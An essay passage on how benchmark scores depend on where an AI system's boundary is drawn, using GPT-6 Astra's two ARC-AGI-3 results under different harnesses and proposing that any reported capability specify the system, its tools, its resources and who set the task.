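The distinction between reasoning ability and power depends partly on where we draw the system's boundary, as it did for Stalin and his security apparatus. If the system is only a program, a test of what it can do mostly measures how well it reasons. If the system also includes the program's bank account, passwords and staff, the same test measures something much closer to power.

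### One model with two scores

The boundary of the system being tested can be unclear even in a puzzle game. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and goal by acting. A language model can't play without a harness, the surrounding software that presents each position, passes the model's actions to the game and controls what the model can see of its earlier work. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* lists prompts, tools, memory and error recovery among the parts of a harness.

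On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed. These features preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long record so that the model can continue, which is called compaction.

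The scores compare the number of actions Astra needed on each level with a human baseline, and are not the percentage of games it won. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline. ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

Astra's headline scores also come from different settings for how much it reasons. The full results report the two changes separately, with the cost of each run.

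| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

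We can't say how much of the improvement comes from the harness and how much from the reasoning, because the split depends on which we change first. With low effort in the Standard harness, the score is 17.5%. Raising the effort to the maximum adds 45.2 points, and then changing the harness adds 35.9. If we change the harness first, that adds 80.5 points, and raising the effort then adds only 0.6. The final score is 98.6% in either order. We should also be cautious about small differences in the table, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each result.

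TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scores higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. It adds that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. That comparison was misleading, but the article's title overstates the harness's role, because the adapter's memory features don't produce a score of 99.9% with just any model.

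For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official July harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, the model scored 38.3%. That is still far below Astra's score, although the public games are somewhat harder than those in the table.

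A more elaborate harness can close most of that gap. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.35% for the same GPT-5.6 Sol. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. ARC Prize did not verify the score. When a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again with more reasoning effort and kept the better result.

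Neither of Astra's scores measures the model alone. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, in which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed. The Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to use Astra or worry about it.

The adapter also seems closer to the conditions of the human baseline, in which people could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier but had no scratch pad or code interpreter. ARC Prize tried Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs, and described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That description seems right, although it's hard to separate memory from tools completely. A person who forgot every thought and had to rely on written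 notes would be at a severe disadvantage, but no person can store their reasoning as exactly as a computer can.

Even the cost of the human players depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. ARC Prize paid players $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 a game. At the price of electricity, the energy a player's brain used in a session would cost about 0.6 cents, so the payment was roughly 19,000 times the energy cost.

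### What to report with a score

Disputes like the one over Astra would be easier to settle if anyone who reported a capability specified the system, its tools, its resources and who set the task. The table lists these details for some of the cases above.

| Result | System | Tools | Resources | Who set the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra with notes it wrote | None beyond the game's controls | Maximum effort, $26,098 | ARC Prize |
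| 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra with retained reasoning and compaction | None beyond the game's controls | High effort, $18,817 | ARC Prize |
| 95.35% on the public games, unverified | GPT-5.6 Sol with Schema | Programs it writes and runs | A second attempt at games that scored below 80 | ARC Prize |
| A new smartphone | A corporation and its suppliers | Factories and design software | Staff, money and time | Managers |
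| A supply of pencils | A market | Everything its members own | Their labour and materials | Nobody in particular, though buyers decide what sells |

ARC Prize already follows much of this rule. It reports the two harnesses separately, and its testing policy requires it to declare any use of tools. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the earlier table exceeded that, so readers need the actual cost as well as the policy.

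The list of tools and resources could keep growing, because Astra also depended on the people who wrote its training data and the engineers who built its chips. A practical limit is to include only what someone would have to supply again to repeat the result. Training happens once, so it should be counted separately, but a human assistant who corrects the model's mistakes on every task belongs on the list. Where credit is still in dispute, evaluators can replace one part at a time, as ARC Prize did with the harness, or compare how much work a user has to do with and without the system, as in the translation-cost test.

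Naming who set the task matters because finding a good problem can be harder than solving it. Suppose an AI company reports that its programs did nearly all the work on its next model, while its researchers chose which ideas to pursue and rejected the bad results. The company as a whole can design better AI, but its programs may not be able to without the researchers. Good's argument about machines that design better machines would apply fully only to a system that could also do the researchers' work.
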